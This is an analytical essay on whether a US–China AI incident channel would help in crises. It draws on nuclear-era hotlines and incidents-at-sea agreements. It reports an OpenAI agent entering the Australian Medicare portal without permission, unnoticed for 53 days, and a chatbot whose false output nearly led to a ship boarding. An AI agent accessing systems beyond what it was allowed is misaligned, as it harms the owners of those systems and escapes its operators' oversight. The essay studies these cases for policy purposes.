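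Vladimir Putin joined the two leaders in Shenzhen for a separate declaration. The three affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, in China Military's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI, and it sets no deadline or format for the talks, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. Still, this dialogue might suit rules on AI in nuclear command better than the US–China one, because it includes Russia, which has shown more interest in automation. Xi also called for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises at the meeting, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*.

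### Proposals for something stronger

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would agree on how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave when they meet other forces. An uncrewed boat might have to keep a minimum distance from a foreign warship, for example, and turn away if it lost contact with its operators.

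Unlike a promise to keep people in charge, such a rule can be checked without inspecting software, because a captain can see whether the other boat turned away. Software can also follow a distance rule more exactly than an annoyed crew would. The rule is weakest in unexpected encounters, which human captains resolved using judgement and radio. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, near the ship that had launched it, and ignored the Americans' radio calls to leave it alone. China returned the drone five days later. An incidents agreement could at least settle in advance whether a state may pick up another's drone.

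In their Brookings papers from a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing, Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang mainly propose that people keep authority over certain cyberattacks, and that the US and Chinese governments share a definition of human control and have a hotline. The first proposal would be most useful for attacks on nuclear command networks. It would oblige each military to restrict its AI agents' access in advance, though an agent could still enter such a network by accident. If an intrusion happened anyway, the victim would have some reason to think that nobody had approved it.

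Even a shared definition would be hard to agree on, because the Pentagon has deliberately left its own standard vague. The two governments could start with a narrow definition, such as a named officer who can stop the system before it causes harm, and negotiate the rest later.

Ioana Puscas's *AI and International Security* (2023), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, offers a broader range of measures. It maps the risks of military AI so that states can match a measure to each. Governments can exchange their national policies and testing practices, name contact points, or adopt codes of conduct. States that distrust each other can begin with an easy measure, though they can also stop there. Exchanging policy documents would not have helped with either of the two incidents below.

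### Would a call have stopped the ship boarding?

The officers preparing to board the Chinese ship apparently did not know that AI was involved, so they had no reason to give notice of an AI incident. After officials found the error and called off the boarding, there was no confrontation left to de-escalate.

Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest what the new channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, expects notifications when an agent gets into websites or networks without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. The ship case fits none of these descriptions, because the AI misinformed an American and did nothing to China.

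An ordinary diplomatic call would have been more useful. Washington could have asked Beijing for the cargo documents or for permission to inspect the ship, as it did with the *Yinhe* in 1993. Asking would have warned the crew, who might have thrown the cargo overboard, but American aircraft could have watched for that. The United States already has agreements covering requests to board ships with some countries that register many merchant vessels. Under its 2004 agreement with Liberia, it can ask to board a suspect ship and may go ahead if Liberia does not answer within two hours. China would not accept silence as consent, but it might accept a duty to answer quickly.

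If the boarding had gone ahead, Chinese officials would probably have called first. They would have known that armed Americans were on a Chinese ship, but not that a chatbot was involved. American officials would have known what was in their report and defended it until someone checked the manifest. A call in the first hour could have produced a promise not to shoot and to let the crew go, but no explanation. To give one later, the United States would have had to tell China that it had sent troops on the basis of a chatbot's output.

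### Would a channel have helped with an agent intrusion?

The channel does at least cover agent intrusions. Suppose OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese health portal instead of the Australian Medicare one, and everything else had happened the same way. The table compares the actual delays with two hypothetical cases. In the first, a channel carries the company's message to the other country's leaders within a day. The second adds a law requiring the company to report an intrusion within two days of finding it.

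| Stage | Actual delay | With a channel | With a channel and a reporting law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company notices the intrusion | 53 days | 53 days | 53 days |
| Company reports it | 30 days | 30 days | 2 days |
| Report reaches leaders | 9 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 92 days | 84 days | 56 days |

The channel by itself saves eight days out of 92. Most of the delay is the time the company takes to notice what its agent did. If OpenAI had caught the agent on the same day, as its newer real-time monitoring is meant to do, the total in the last column would fall to three days. Triolo says both governments would first need laws requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents.

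The victim may notice an attack first, as Hugging Face did in July. If an American company's agents had attacked a Chinese firm in that way, Beijing could have called Washington four days before the company knew its agents were responsible, and an honest American official could only have answered that the government did not know. The two sides should therefore agree in advance that "we don't know yet" is an acceptable first reply, as long as a second follows by a fixed time.

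Even a good message can be lost or delayed after it arrives. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket after notifying Russia and other countries. The notice did not reach the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack. President Boris Yeltsin's aides then brought him the case used to authorise a nuclear strike. OpenAI's email was also slow to reach Australia's leaders.

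This affects who should run the US–China channel. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* shows that two economic officials, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, set it up. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff. A message about nuclear command would also have to reach the leaders quickly, as Sisson says, and finance ministries have little practice at that.

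### When silence looks like guilt

Notification also changes what a government can infer from silence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unexplained intrusion is equally likely to be accidental or hostile. A state that knows its agent caused an accident reports it 80 per cent of the time, and a hostile state falsely reports an accident 5 per cent of the time. How strongly a report suggests an accident then depends on whether the state learns of its accidents in time to report them.

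| | State learns of every accident in time | State learns of one accident in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident if it calls | 94% | 62% |
| Chance of an accident if it does not call | 17% | 49% |

In the left column, a call suggests an accident and silence suggests a hostile act. Both are weak evidence in the right column, because a state that has not found the accident cannot report it. A victim that mistook the right column's situation for the left's would take silence to mean the act was 83 per cent likely to be hostile, when the true figure was 51 per cent. A channel between governments that don't know what their companies' agents are doing could therefore make some accidents look worse. This seems to me the best reason to pass the reporting laws first, or at least to tell the other side how much it can infer from silence.

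### When nobody answers

Even a government with something useful to say may fail to get through. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton by telephone for a week, although the two had set up a hotline the year before. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, the American ambassador waited about 12 hours for a meeting with a senior Chinese official. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, who declined.

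Part of the explanation is that Chinese officials often can't speak until their leaders have decided on a position. Taking the call can also look like accepting the other side's account. And Beijing has objected in principle to making close encounters safer. American officials say their Chinese counterparts compare such measures to seat belts for a speeding driver, because they would let American ships and planes keep operating near China's coast at less risk. The *Decatur* encounter of 2018 happened even though the US and China had agreed on rules for meetings at sea four years earlier.

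India was also slow to report an accident in March 2022, when it mistakenly fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, killing nobody. The two armies have a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not told it at once, and India acknowledged the accident publicly only two days later. An embarrassed government may delay calling for the same reason OpenAI did, to find out what happened before admitting anything.

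These cases show the risk of any plan that needs a conversation within an hour. A written notice depends less on the other side's mood, because the recipient can read it without agreeing to talk. The first Washington–Moscow hotline, set up in 1963, used teleprinters rather than telephones, partly to allow time for translation and thought. In an AI accident, a notice could give the developer's name, the time, the affected addresses and a command that stops the agent. The receiving country's engineers could test some of this immediately without trusting the sender. The sender would have to reveal a little about its systems, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

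### The case for having them anyway

Calls have helped when one side had a specific move to explain. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* off Egypt. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier that American carrier aircraft were heading there only to investigate. Soviet commanders could otherwise have taken them for American planes joining the war. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart after intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack, and told him that none was coming. That fear rested on a misreading of American intentions, and a false AI report might cause a similar misreading.

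The public record probably makes crisis calls look less effective than they are, because refused calls get more press coverage than routine calls that clear up a mistake. A channel can be worth having even if it sometimes fails, since it needs only a few staff and a secure line. Its main risk is that one side will read the other's silence as a sign of guilt, and the two sides can discuss that risk beforehand.

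Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the current relationship allows, though he believes dialogue could still build some confidence. If he is right, it makes sense for both governments to make more use of the channel they have already accepted. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline tested it every hour, the Americans by sending passages from books. American and Chinese staff could run similar tests with simulated intrusions while tensions are low, to measure how long it takes to find out whose agent was responsible.
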